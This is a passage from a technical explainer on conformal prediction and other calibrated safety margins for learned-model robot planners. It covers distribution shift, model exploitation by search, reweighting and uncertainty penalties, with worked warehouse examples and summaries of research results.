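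With random plans, this is harmless, because the robot would cross the patch in only 0.5% of runs. But if the slippery route is also the shortest and the planner looks for short routes, the robot may take it every time. The real path would then leave the margin in nearly every run, despite the 90% guarantee. Using 100 plans per problem would help, since 39% of the calibration problems would then include a plan that crosses the patch, but it would take 10,000 executions.

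It may be better to use the same effort to look for bad plans deliberately. For each calibration problem, the builder can include the plans that the deployed planner ranks highest, along with some random ones. The score then covers the plans that the search is most likely to choose, although this doesn't restore the proof.

### Dividing the permitted failure over the steps

The alternative to scoring whole runs is to calibrate the model's error on a single step and calculate how such errors add up. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) describes SLS², a planner that does this for robots planning directly from camera images.

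Its model compresses each image into a short list of numbers, 12 in two of the tasks, and adds the change since the previous image. It predicts how an action will alter these numbers. The calibration score is the one-step prediction error, scaled to allow for some numbers being harder to predict than others. The conformal quantile then gives an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that should contain the next step's prediction error.

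A plan of T steps can leave its ellipsoid at any step. To keep the total probability of this at or below δ, SLS² limits each step's probability to δ/T. The position in the sorted list becomes (n + 1)(1 − δ/T), rounded up. For a 5% limit over 20 steps, each step gets 0.25%, so the method needs at least 399 calibration cases.

| Permitted failure | Steps | Minimum runs, one score per run | Minimum transitions, one score per step |
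|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 99 |
| 5% | 20 | 19 | 399 |
| 1% | 60 | 99 | 5,999 |

Twenty runs of 20 steps contain 400 transitions, so the two methods may need about the same amount of driving. But transitions from one run are often alike. If a robot's wheels pull to the left, 400 transitions from that robot all contain the same pull and provide no information about the rest of the fleet. With the minimum amount of data, the margin is also just the largest error observed. Nath and colleagues used far more data, between 80,000 and 200,000 transitions per task, half for the quantile and half for learning the shape of the errors.

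SLS² then plans a path together with rules for correcting deviations from it. It calculates a tube containing every state the robot could reach if each one-step error stayed within its ellipsoid, and requires the whole tube to satisfy the safety constraint. The tube starts at the current state and can widen as errors accumulate, but the corrections limit how much it widens. The margin can therefore be small near the start, whereas Natraj and colleagues use a fixed radius.

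The planner must also detect constraint violations from the compressed images. Nath and colleagues trained a classifier to do this and calibrated its threshold on images that violate the constraint, so that it should miss at most a chosen share of them. Another constraint keeps the tube within a region that contains about 90% of the calibration states.

#### What the tests showed

In simulated tests, Nath and colleagues compared SLS² with a version that had the same constraints but no tubes. In one task, a robot arm had to move a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 centimetres. SLS² kept the gripper below the limit in 94% of trials, and the version without tubes did so in 31%. In another task, two arms moved a rope over an obstacle. SLS² was safe in 100% of trials and the version without tubes in 69%. In a third task, both versions were always safe. SLS² had 35 trials per task, so the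 differences for the cube and the rope are too large to be luck, but SLS² could still have a true failure rate of 8% on the rope task.

The settings were looser than these results suggest. The permitted failure rate over each 10-step tube was 10% for the cube and 40% for the rope. The planner makes a new plan after every action, so a 50-step task extends well beyond one tube. A 10% limit over 10 steps allows 1% per step, which adds up to 50% over the task. Nath and colleagues also ran the rope task on physical arms, but without the tubes and safety constraints.

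The theorem guarantees that the real state, as the model represents it, stays in the tube. It assumes that execution errors are exchangeable with the calibration errors at every step, and that the planner's linear approximation of the motion is accurate enough for the tube calculation to be correct. A claim about collisions also requires the classifier to recognize danger everywhere in the tube.

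The method requires held-out calibration data, but according to an appendix, the calibration set comes from the same expert runs used to train the models. If the models were trained on the same transitions, their errors on them will be smaller than on new ones, and the ellipsoids will be too small. Nath and colleagues argue that the expert runs resemble what the planner encounters. Anyone who repeats the method should set aside whole runs before training starts.

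### What the average hides

A conformal guarantee of 90% is an average over both the calibration sets that the builder might have collected and the tasks that the robot might receive.

#### Lucky and unlucky calibration sets

Once the builder has collected the calibration runs, the margin is fixed and covers a fixed share of future runs, which may be above or below 90%. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, if the runs are independent, this share follows a beta distribution with a variance of about α(1 − α)/(n + 2). With 100 calibration runs and a 90% target, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points.

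The margin falls short of 90% coverage for about 45% of calibration sets. For about one set in 18, it covers less than 85% of future runs, so it fails more than 1.5 times as often as the builder intended. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) describes this lower tail of the coverage distribution as a measure of how often calibration samples are unfavourable, which the usual guarantee does not control.

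The remedy is to take a larger score from the list. With 100 runs, the usual procedure takes the 91st smallest score, but the 96th covers at least 90% of future runs with 95% confidence. To bound the failure rate at 1% with the same confidence, the builder needs 299 runs and must use the largest score. A re-test with no failures needs the same number of rollouts, but these must be real runs. The stronger guarantee also requires the runs to be independent, not just exchangeable.

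Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compare this approach with a holdout test, where the builder fixes a margin and then counts how many fresh runs exceed it. They stress that a conformal guarantee requires choosing the failure rate before seeing the data. If the builder chooses the failure rate after seeing the results, the guarantee has to allow for every count that could have occurred, which weakens it.

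Suppose 3 of 100 runs exceed a margin that was fixed in advance. The holdout test shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at most 7.6%, while the corrected conformal calculation gives 13.2% for the same data. A builder should therefore use conformal prediction to choose a margin for a given failure rate, and a holdout test to judge a margin that already exists.

#### Easy and hard tasks

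A margin can meet its target on average and still fail for one group of tasks, just as the earlier 1% bound didn't hold for the loading bay. Suppose 90% of deliveries use the aisles and stay within 5 centimetres of their predicted paths, while the other 10% cross the loading bay and stray by 20 centimetres. A margin of 5 centimetres meets a target of covering 90% of deliveries, but covers none of those across the bay. More calibration data would not change this, because the margin already meets its target.

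Ideally, the margin would cover 90% of runs for each exact situation. Marques and Berenson cite a proof that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee this from finite data unless it makes the margin uselessly large. The usual compromise is to divide the situations into groups and calibrate a separate margin for each. The bay then gets a margin of 20 centimetres, and the aisles keep theirs.

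For a 1% failure rate, each group needs at least 99 runs of its own, so 10 groups need at least 990. If one group makes up only 2% of deliveries, the builder must record about 5,000 ordinary deliveries to get 99 from that group. Deliberately making extra runs in the rare group takes far fewer runs. The builder must also define the groups without using the runs that set the margins.

Marques and Berenson's method, OCULAR, forms the groups from the robot's camera view, speed and intended action. It can learn that driving fast on ice leads to large errors and apply that to an icy road where the robot has never driven. This assumes that ice is equally slippery everywhere and that the camera can distinguish it from safe ground. In simulation, OCULAR was about as safe as methods that needed data from the test environment. Its guarantee covers a single step and holds on average within each group,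 so a particular corner of the loading bay could still be worse than the rest.

### Accepting a harmful action is not the same as failing

Conformal prediction can also calibrate a warning instead of a margin, and the resulting guarantee is easy to misread. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and spilling the rice counted as a failure. Before acting, the robot simulated its next movements and predicted the probability of a spill. It went ahead if that probability was below a threshold and otherwise held still.

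The camera could detect a spill but not whether the bottle was full. A model that used only the camera predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A second model also used a touch sensor in the gripper, which gave some information about the bottle's contents, and it made this mistake for only one sequence.

Kim and colleagues then recorded 50 spills with each model and used them to set the threshold, so that the robot would accept at most 12% of the actions that lead to a spill. The camera-only robot had to hold still whenever the predicted probability of a spill was 2% or more. The threshold for the robot with touch was 24%. They tested each robot 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

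| Result | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full bottle: poured, causing a spill | 7 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| Empty bottle: poured, harmlessly | 9 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Spills as a share of all 100 runs | 7% | 7% |
| Spills as a share of pours carried out | 44% | 19% |

Both robots spilled in 14% of the runs with a full bottle, which is consistent with the 12% target given only 50 runs. But the target is a probability given that the action would cause a spill, so it doesn't determine what share of all runs, or of accepted actions, fail.

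The first depends on how often dangerous situations arise. The same robots would spill in 1.4% of runs if one bottle in ten were full, and in 14% if every bottle were full. The second also depends on how many safe actions the robot accepts. The camera-only robot rejected most harmless pours, so a large share of the pours it carried out were harmful. A planner with a chance constraint is supposed to return a plan with a low failure probability, and a 12% limit on accepting harmful actions doesn't guarantee that.

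Repeated attempts make the difference larger. Kim and colleagues ended each run at the first spill or the first refusal. If a robot could instead propose a new harmful action after each refusal, and each had an independent 12% chance of acceptance, it would carry out at least one within ten attempts 72% of the time.

#### Hazards the sensors do not show

Calibration made the camera-only robot more cautious, but the robot still could not detect what was in the bottle. As a result, it poured in only 18% of the runs with an empty bottle, where pouring was safe, compared with 60% for the robot with touch. A planner that can't distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones can meet a strict failure limit only by refusing to act in both.

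In a second experiment, the camera couldn't reliably show the failure even while it was happening. The arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A safety controller trained on ordinary camera images failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. One that also had an infrared camera, which shows heat, lifted it every time.

Kim and colleagues then trained a third model that received only ordinary images but had to predict the infrared ones as well. Its controller lifted the pan in all 20 trials without using an infrared camera. It lifted the pan earlier and at more varied temperatures than the controller with infrared, because it still couldn't measure how hot the wax was. The extra training seems to have taught the model that lifting the pan prevents overheating.

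A planner can learn unsafe behaviour from data that shows failures too late. In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle had to leave a hot area before it overheated, but ordinary images showed the damage only after it left. The controller trained on those images kept the vehicle in the hot area, where it overheated without ever appearing burnt.

A simple accuracy figure can hide this problem. A classifier correctly labelled the wax as safe or overheated 87% of the time from ordinary images and 97% of the time from infrared images. But most of the images showed safe wax. When Kim and colleagues gave both classes equal weight, the accuracy for ordinary images fell to 63%, where guessing would score 50%.

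The same blind spot can spoil the calibration data. Kim and colleagues used the infrared camera to label which wax had overheated. If they had relied on the ordinary camera, they would have recorded many failures as safe runs, and no choice of quantile would have corrected that. For the warehouse robot, a collision log should therefore come from bump sensors or shelf inspections, not from the camera the planner uses to avoid collisions.

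## Testing whether the calibration holds for the actions the planner chooses

A conformal margin covers new runs at the stated rate only if they resemble the calibration runs. Distribution shift can make them differ, either because the planner chooses actions that the recordings rarely contain or because the world itself changes.

The planner can cause a distribution shift even when the warehouse floor, the robot and the model stay the same. Suppose a builder records 200 moves under an older, slower controller. Of these, 190 are ordinary moves that end within 5 cm of the predicted position, and the other 10 are fast turns with errors from 11 to 20 cm. The margin for 90% coverage is the 181st smallest error, which is at most 5 cm. If a new planner that looks for quick routes makes fast turns half the time, the margin covers only about half of its moves.

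### How search finds the model's mistakes

A planner chooses new actions by how well its plans score in the model, and a plan can score well because it is good or because the model is wrong about it. Model exploitation is the tendency of a search to choose plans that score well because of the model's errors. Unlike the optimizer's curse, it doesn't show up in fresh rollouts from the model.

Suppose the model wrongly rates one route in 1,000 as both safe and unusually fast. A planner that compares 100 random candidates finds at least one such route in 10% of deliveries, and a planner that compares 2,000 finds one in 86%. The planner takes such a route whenever it finds one, because the route looks faster than the others.

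In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this effect with the cross-entropy method, the kind of repeated sampling that the planner in the SALT study used. Each round samples 300 action sequences and keeps the best 30. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every round, whereas most tests execute only the final plan. In a simulated task where an agent must pass through a door into another room, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The search found a successful plan for 122 problems in at least one round, but its final plan failed on 64 of them.

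They also executed 50 candidates from single rounds and compared the predicted costs with the real ones. At round 10, on average 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their real costs. At round 20, only 44% did, so by then the search was selecting candidates mostly because of the model's errors.

Tian and colleagues traced the trouble in the door task to the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions changed by only one. The model therefore predicted half the true movement, and the search selected actions that were too large because of this error. The model's error on held-out data looked normal. Retraining on corrected positions cut the share of solved problems that the final plan lost from 52% to 5%.

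Neither the predicted cost nor the distance between the predicted final state and the nearest training data separated failing plans from successful ones much better than chance. This makes sense, because the search optimizes the predicted path to look successful. Restricting actions to the range of the training data cut the losses in the door task to 37%, but made no difference in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. Only 3% of the actions in that task were out of range, and the failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

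A check that compares a plan's actions with its predicted states did better. A small network infers the total action that would produce the change between each pair of successive predicted states, and the search penalizes plans whose actions don't match. This raised success in the door task from 39% to 76%. But Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner, and the check gave no significant benefit to the six that had lost at most 8% of the problems they had solved. In one, success fell from 67% to 52%. Measuring the losses first can therefore help a builder decide whether to add the check.

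The failures in these tests were missed goals, and replanning fixed many of them. In the door task, the standard search reached 88% success by its second plan when each search stopped after 10 rounds. Replanning helps less when the first bad plan ends in a collision.

#### Earlier work on model exploitation

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls the planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model", an idea older than today's learned models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces related talk of "exploiting" a model to a 1996 paper by Schneider on learning control. Deisenroth and Rasmussen, who developed PILCO, wrote about "model bias" in 2011. In 2018, Kurutach and colleagues wrote that learned policies exploit regions where the model had little data. The phrase "model exploitation" became standard after papers by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and Janner and colleagues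 in 2019.

The 2026 paper also defines the idea precisely, calling a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. It proves that, in worlds with finitely many states and actions, almost every imperfect model is exploitable when the set of possible policies is large enough, even if the set contains only near-optimal policies. The exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly or rate them all the same.

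This proves that a misranked pair exists, but not that a search will find it or that the difference matters. The paper therefore also bounds the size of the disagreement. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, let δ be the largest total variation distance between the model and reality for any single step, and let H be the effective horizon, which depends on how heavily the planner discounts later rewards. Rearranged, the paper's formula rules out cases where the model prefers one policy, and reality the other, each by more than

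H(H − 1) / (H − 1 + 1/δ).

On the polished floor, δ is 0.01. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, the limit equals the maximum reward for one step. With 60 steps, it is about 22 times that reward, out of a possible 60 times, so the limit offers little protection.

### Reweighting the calibration data

The old recordings may still be usable if the builder knows how the planner's choices differ from the recorded ones. Weighted conformal prediction counts each recorded case according to how much more often the planner produces cases like it:

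weight = (how often the planner meets this situation ÷ how often the recordings do) × (how often the planner takes this action there ÷ how often the recorded controller did).

In the example, fast turns rose from 5% of moves to 50%, so each recorded fast turn has a weight of 10. Ordinary moves fell from 95% to 50%, so each has a weight of 0.53. The 190 ordinary moves have a total weight of 100, as do the 10 fast turns. To set the margin for a new fast turn, the builder adds it to the list with a weight of 10 and treats its error as infinite, because the error is still unknown. The margin is the smallest error for which cases with errors up to that size make up at least 90% of the total weight of 210. This gives a margin of 19 cm instead of 5 cm.

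The drawback of the correction is that the margin now depends mostly on 10 recorded turns. The effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, falls from 200 to 38.

#### What Mittal and Gupta found

*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) tested the correction on recordings of a real robot arm. It used an existing model, unchanged, that predicts the next camera image in compressed form. The data were 192 single-step transitions from 15 runs in which the arm picked up, pushed or folded things. The model's errors tended to be larger when the arm moved further, with a correlation of 0.80.

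The experiment imitated a change of policy by drawing calibration cases mainly from the small movements and test cases mainly from the large ones. It used three strengths of shift, plus a control with no shift. Each trial used 500 calibration draws and 10,000 test draws, and was repeated 50 times. The target was 90% coverage.

| Total variation distance between calibration and test cases | No weights | Exact weights | Learned weights | Learned weights, capped at 5 | Effective sample size, learned weights |
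|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 25% | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 64% | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

At the strongest shift, the ordinary margin missed 45% of new cases instead of 10%, although neither the model nor the physics had changed. Weighting reduced the miss rate to about 9%.

A builder rarely knows the exact weights. Mittal and Gupta estimated them by training a classifier to distinguish calibration cases from test cases. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a case an 80% chance of coming from the planner, the estimated weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Training doesn't require the outcomes of the moves, so a builder can use moves that the planner has proposed but not executed. This works best for the first step, because the situations the robot meets later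 depend on what happens when it acts.

Errors in the weights can reduce coverage by at most the total variation distance between the planner's real mix of cases and the mix that the weights imply. At the strongest shift, this distance was at most 0.9 percentage points for the learned weights, so coverage was guaranteed to be at least 89.1% instead of 90%. Capping the weights to prevent a few cases from dominating raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125, but it also increased the distance to 18.7 points, and coverage fell to 83.8%.

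The test favoured the method because it involved no planner, drew the calibration and test cases from the same 192 transitions, and gave the classifier exactly the feature that defined the shift. The method also assumes that a case from the planner has the same distribution of errors as a recorded case with the same description. Model exploitation can break this assumption. If the description includes only the size of a movement, the weights correct for the planner's tendency to choose large movements, but not for its tendency to choose the large movements that the model overrates.

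With weighting, strict limits also require far more data. For a new case with weight w, the margin is finite only if the recorded weights add up to at least w(1/α − 1). Exact weights average 1 over the recordings, so a 1% limit and a weight of 20 require about 2,000 recorded cases, compared with 99 without weighting. This guarantee covers only one step, and covering a whole run means multiplying the action ratios of all its steps. If the planner is 10% more likely than the old controller to take each of the 60 actions in a run, the run has a weight of about 300, and a 1% limit requires about 30,000 recorded runs.

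### Where the recordings contain no similar action

Weighting can't help if the recordings contain no fast turns, because there are none to weight more heavily. With exact weights, the problem at least shows up in the margin. If only one of the 200 recorded moves were a fast turn, its weight would be 100, and the margin for a new fast turn would be infinite.

Learned weights can hide the problem. Mittal and Gupta restricted the classifier's probabilities to between 5% and 95%, so no weight could exceed 19. Suppose a builder does the same with 500 recorded moves, all ordinary. Each has a weight of 0.5, for a total of 250, and a new fast turn has a weight of 19. The turn makes up only 7% of the combined weight, so the procedure returns a finite margin of at most 5 cm for a manoeuvre that nobody has recorded. With 200 recorded moves, the share would have been 16% and the margin infinite, so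 the extra irrelevant data made the gap harder to notice.

The direct remedy is to record the missing actions. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) takes this approach for planners that improve a plan by following the slope of the predicted cost, since nothing keeps such a search near the training data. Its method repeatedly corrects the trajectories the planner produces and retrains the model on them. After retraining, the builder needs to redo the calibration on separate runs.

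#### Extrapolating from nearby data

A robot sometimes has to cross a region where it has no recordings. *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, by Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), weights each calibration case by ρ^d, where d is its distance from the planned state and command, and ρ is between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5, a case three units away has a weight of 1/8. They assume that the distribution of errors changes only gradually with distance. A sudden change, such as at the edge of a wet patch, would violate this assumption.

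In a simulated test with a car outside its training region, the first errors fell outside the predicted bounds, but later errors fell within them as the planner added new observations to its calibration set. Surprisingly, coverage was better with fewer initial calibration cases. A calculation suggests why. Each step's permitted failure rate in these tests was 0.67%, so the margin is finite only while the recorded weights add up to at least 149. With ρ = 0.5 and all cases at the same distance, the margin becomes infinite beyond 3.7 units for 2,000 cases and beyond 4.7 units for 4,000. Adding distant cases therefore keeps the margin finite farther from the data, without providing more information about errors where the car is.

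In another task, the car had to cross an unrecorded region with different friction. The planner with these margins succeeded in all 10 runs, and one without margins succeeded in 8. With a simulated quadcopter, the planner succeeded in 8 of 10 runs with margins and 4 of 10 without. One of the two quadcopter failures with margins involved a collision. Ten runs per task are too few to establish a failure rate.

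#### Limiting how far a new policy may depart from an old one

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) warn that calibrated bounds stop being valid once someone uses them to select a policy, because of the selection effect behind the optimizer's curse. Their method starts from a policy known to be safe and lets the new policy be at most β times as likely to take any action in the same situation. It raises β step by step from a cautious value and stops before the calibrated risk estimate exceeds the allowed level.

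If the safe policy takes a shelf-side shortcut 1% of the time and β is 3, the new policy may take it at most 3% of the time. An action the safe policy never takes remains forbidden, which avoids the problem of missing data. The method requires both policies to assign a probability to each action, but many planners return only the action with the best score. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules, not on robots.

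### Running a second planner on the same model

A builder can find out how much the planner contributes to failures by replacing it and keeping everything else the same. If another planner avoids a failure using only the same model, cost function and computing budget, the model did not make that failure unavoidable. Yin and colleagues used this method to attribute at least 55% of the original failures in their tests to the search, or at least 38% after allowing for chance at 95% confidence.

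The models take actions in blocks of five, but the original search sampled the five actions independently, so they tended to cancel out. The new search sampled one action and repeated it for all five steps. For one model on a navigation task, this change removed 11 of 13 failures, while switching to a newer prediction network removed only 2. It is unclear whether the models caused the failures that remained across all the tests, since an even better planner might avoid some of them.

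The same change had mixed effects on NG, a planner that executes the single best-scoring candidate. Cross-entropy search instead executes the average of its best candidates. NG solved more tasks on two navigation benchmarks, but on a third benchmark, where the robot pushes a block, its successes fell from 52 to 34 out of 96. Yin and colleagues examined 24 of the block-pushing tasks more closely, using the same model for both planners.

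| Planner and type of action | Planned moves outside the training range | Median cost, predicted | Median cost, reached | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, independent actions | 0% | 0.089 | 0.147 | 17 of 24 |
| Cross-entropy, held actions | 0.7% | 0.075 | 0.081 | 21 of 24 |
| NG, independent actions | 5.6% | 0.123 | 0.278 | 11 of 24 |
| NG, held actions | 35.4% | 0.132 | 0.535 | 6 of 24 |

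With held actions, 35.4% of NG's planned moves went further than any in the training data, and the final cost of its plans was four times the predicted cost. Averaging many candidates keeps a plan away from such extremes. But staying within the range of the training data did not make the predicted cost accurate, because the cross-entropy plans with independent actions never left that range and their final cost was still well above the prediction.

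A reader can run the same diagnostic in four steps:

1. Fix the model, the cost function, the number of rollouts and a set of test tasks.
2. Run the present planner and at least one other that proposes or selects plans differently. The second planner must not use any extra knowledge of the world.
3. For every executed plan, record the predicted result, the real result and the share of moves outside the training range.
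4. Save the best plan at several points during each search, and execute those plans too, in a simulator or a safe area.

If the second planner fails less often, the difference is a lower bound on how much the first planner's search adds to its failure rate, but if it fails more often, the comparison doesn't show how much the search adds. A gap between predicted and real results suggests model exploitation if it grows during the search or differs sharply between planners. For a planner with a failure bound, the predicted result is its estimated failure probability and the real result is the share of executions that fail.

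The test can also find no sign of a problem. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* compared the predicted and received returns of several planners to check whether a gradient-based search exploits the model more than random sampling does. At the shortest horizon, predicted returns exceeded received returns by 2.05 to 2.19 points for every planner, and the gaps were only slightly larger at longer horizons. Part of the gap came from the model's estimate of later rewards, which was deliberately biased towards good outcomes. The paper found no evidence that combining the gradient-based search with sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone.

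### When the environment changes

All of these checks assume that the same action in the same situation still has the same distribution of results. Polishing the floor changes that distribution, and weights based on old recordings can't correct for the change. In robust conformal prediction, the builder instead assumes a maximum size for the shift, and the method enlarges the margin enough to cover every shift up to that size.

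The size of a shift can be measured by total variation, which means a shift of size r changes the probability of any event by at most r. A margin that covered 99.5% of runs before the shift then covers at least 99.5% − r afterwards. To keep a 1% limit under a shift of half a percentage point, the builder calibrates for 0.5%, which needs at least 199 runs. If the assumed shift is one percentage point or more, no finite margin can guarantee the 1% limit. This rules the method out for the polished floor, where the share of deliveries with at least one slip rises from 30% to 62%.

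The other common option is to limit how much any prediction error can grow. If none grows by more than 5 cm, adding 5 cm to the margin is enough, however many runs the change affects.

When the real shift exceeds the assumed one, coverage under a total variation limit falls by at most one point for each extra point of shift, but coverage under a limit on growth can fall to zero. Suppose all errors were between 18 and 20 cm and the builder set a margin of 25 cm. If every error then grows by 10 cm, they all exceed the margin.

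*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep the assumed shift small by tracking the cause of the change. The planner observes a quantity such as traffic density and uses a generative model to produce synthetic prediction errors for the current value of that quantity. The extra margin then has to cover only the difference between the synthetic errors and the real ones. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can know the size of that difference without prior knowledge, so they estimate it from a few runs under the new conditions or, if there are none, from the most similar conditions already recorded. The second method depends on the new conditions being close to the recorded ones.

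In the simulated test, a vehicle had to avoid two moving obstacles. The obstacles' speeds and goals had ten variations, five of which supplied training data. When the vehicle planned once and never corrected its path, margins from a single fixed dataset led to frequent collisions. Synthetic data without the extra margin also led to violations. With both, the vehicle was almost always safe, and coverage stayed at the 90% target in all ten variations. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even when coverage was poor, so a low collision rate does not show that the margins are valid.

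### When other agents react to the planner

People and other vehicles change their behaviour in response to the robot. If the robot drives closer to a pedestrian, the pedestrian may step aside or stop, and margins calibrated on the robot's earlier, more cautious driving may no longer hold. Recalibrating after every change doesn't solve the problem, because the new margin changes the robot's plan, which changes the pedestrian's behaviour again.

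Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, resolve this circularity by limiting how fast the margin can shrink. The robot starts with a margin wide enough to be safe. In each round, it collects new runs and calculates the conformal margin q from them. The next margin is q plus an allowance for how much the pedestrian might react to the change of plan. This allowance is κ times the change in the margin, where κ combines how strongly the plan responds to the margin and how strongly the pedestrian responds to the plan.

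Suppose the current margin is 2 m, the new runs give q = 1 m, and κ is 0.25. The next margin is 1.2 m, because reducing the margin by 0.8 m could make the pedestrian deviate by another 0.2 m. If the true κ were 0.5, the pedestrian could deviate by up to 1.4 m, and the 1.2 m margin would be too small. The guarantee therefore depends on κ being an upper limit on how strongly the pedestrian reacts to a change in the margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow a builder to estimate this limit from data, but the estimate can be too low if the strongest reactions never occurred during the recordings.

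In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian, the method kept coverage at its 90% target while the margin shrank to about 0.78 m. Plain recalibration, which used q without an allowance, had coverage near zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the margin settled. Coverage also collapsed when the margins were never updated from about 0.54 m.

In a second simulation, with a quadcopter flying among five others, every version avoided all collisions. The other aircraft had learned to fly among agents that avoid collisions, so they reacted little to the change of plan. The formula for the next margin works for any κ below 1, but the proof that the margins converge requires κ below one third, so the proof does not cover this test, where κ was 0.6.

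*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that other methods for reacting agents give weaker guarantees. Reweighting for a changed policy guarantees coverage only on average over possible calibration sets. One method of repeated recalibration converges under certain conditions but does not guarantee coverage after each update. Methods that adjust the margin during operation control only the long-run share of misses, so many misses can occur in the first weeks if few occur later.

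## Making the planner more cautious where the model is uncertain

Reweighting and recalibration need recorded runs that resemble the planned ones. Where such runs are scarce, a planner can assume that the model's predictions are too favourable, and assume a larger error where there is less data. The warehouse robot then moves normally through aisles it has crossed thousands of times but takes few risks on a ramp it has crossed twice.

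### Adding a penalty for uncertainty

The simplest rule adds a charge for uncertainty to the predicted cost. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call their version CAP. It requires

expected total of (c + κu) ≤ C,

where c is the cost of a step, u measures the model's uncertainty about that step, κ is a weight and C is the limit. If c is 1 at a failure and 0 otherwise, the limit applies to the failure probability. When the numbers of states and actions are finite, u can be 1/√n, where n is how often the recordings contain that action in that state.

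Suppose the limit is 2%, κ = 0.05, and the robot can get round a blocked aisle in four moves, either past the shelves or over the ramp. Each move past the shelves has a predicted risk of 0.3% and 10,000 recordings, so the penalty is 0.05% per move and the total is 1.4%. Each move over the ramp has a predicted risk of 0.05% but 25 recordings, so the penalty is 1% per move and the total is 4.2%. This exceeds the limit, so the planner goes past the shelves. With 2,500 recordings of each ramp move, the ramp's total would be 0.6% and the planner would choose it.

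Ma and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty makes every accepted plan meet the real limit, with high probability. The penalty in the proof is enormous, though. For 64 states, 4 actions and 95% confidence, bringing it down to 0.01 takes about 794,000 recordings of every action in every state. They acknowledge that it can leave the planner with no acceptable plan, so in practice they adjust κ after each real run:

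new κ = old κ + α(cost of the run − C).

With a 1% limit, κ rises by 0.99α after a failure and falls by 0.01α after a clean run. Unlike the adaptive threshold in ConstrainedZero, this update uses real outcomes. Adding up the updates shows that the failure rate over T runs exceeds the limit by at most (final κ − initial κ)/(αT), so the excess shrinks toward zero over more runs as long as κ stops growing. The drawback is that κ keeps falling until a run fails.

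In 100 simulated gridworlds, the adaptive version never broke its limit during training. Fixed weights met the limit on average but broke it in some worlds, because a weight that suited one world was too small for another. In a simulated running task with a speed limit, CAP broke the limit in fewer than 2 of 100 training episodes. In a car-racing task where the car was never supposed to skid, it skidded in about 93 of 200 episodes.

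### Requiring safety under every plausible model

A penalty summarizes uncertainty in one number. The planner can instead keep several complete models, each consistent with the data, and accept a plan only if it meets the failure limit in all of them.

Suppose three models of the floor have slip rates of 0.6%, 1% and 1.6% for the robot. On the five-cell route past the shelves, they predict failure probabilities of 1.5%, 2.5% and 3.9%. A planner that averages these predictions gets 2.6% and accepts the route under a 3% limit. If the third model is right, each delivery on that route has a 3.9% chance of failing. A planner that requires every model's prediction to meet the limit would reject the route.

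If the true model is like one more random draw from the same distribution as the M sampled models, the chance that a given plan is riskier in reality than in all of them is at most 1/(M + 1), which is 17% for 5 models and 1% for 99. This bound holds only for a plan chosen without looking at the samples, so it doesn't cover a plan that the search chose because it passes in all of them.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* solves this by drawing enough models that at least one is probably close to the truth everywhere. It also tightens the limit to cover the remaining gap between that model and the truth. The number of models needed grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. If a random draw has a 5% chance of being close enough in each quantity, and the paper's measure of how far the truth departs from the initial model is 1, the formula gives about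 3,300 models for two quantities and 3.5 million for four.

The tightening is just as demanding, because it grows with the square of the horizon. For a 60-step delivery with two position coordinates, 10 mm of noise per step and a 1% limit, one model would have to match the real motion to within about 20 nanometres, even if the tightening used up the whole 1%. The paper reports that far fewer models are enough in practice.

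Its experiments support the rule more than the formula. On two simulated balancing tasks, the method kept to its cost limit in every episode, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it on both tasks. On a remote-controlled race car, the average-only version had higher collision costs during training. The car experiment used an ensemble (several neural networks trained on the same task), which the proof does not cover.

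Prajapat and colleagues add the condition that every plan must stay safe, and end in a region already known to be safe, under every model that fits the data. New data can only remove models from the set of such models, so the unfinished part of an accepted plan remains valid. If the planner finds no new plan when it replans, the robot can still finish the old one.

### Planning against the worst distribution

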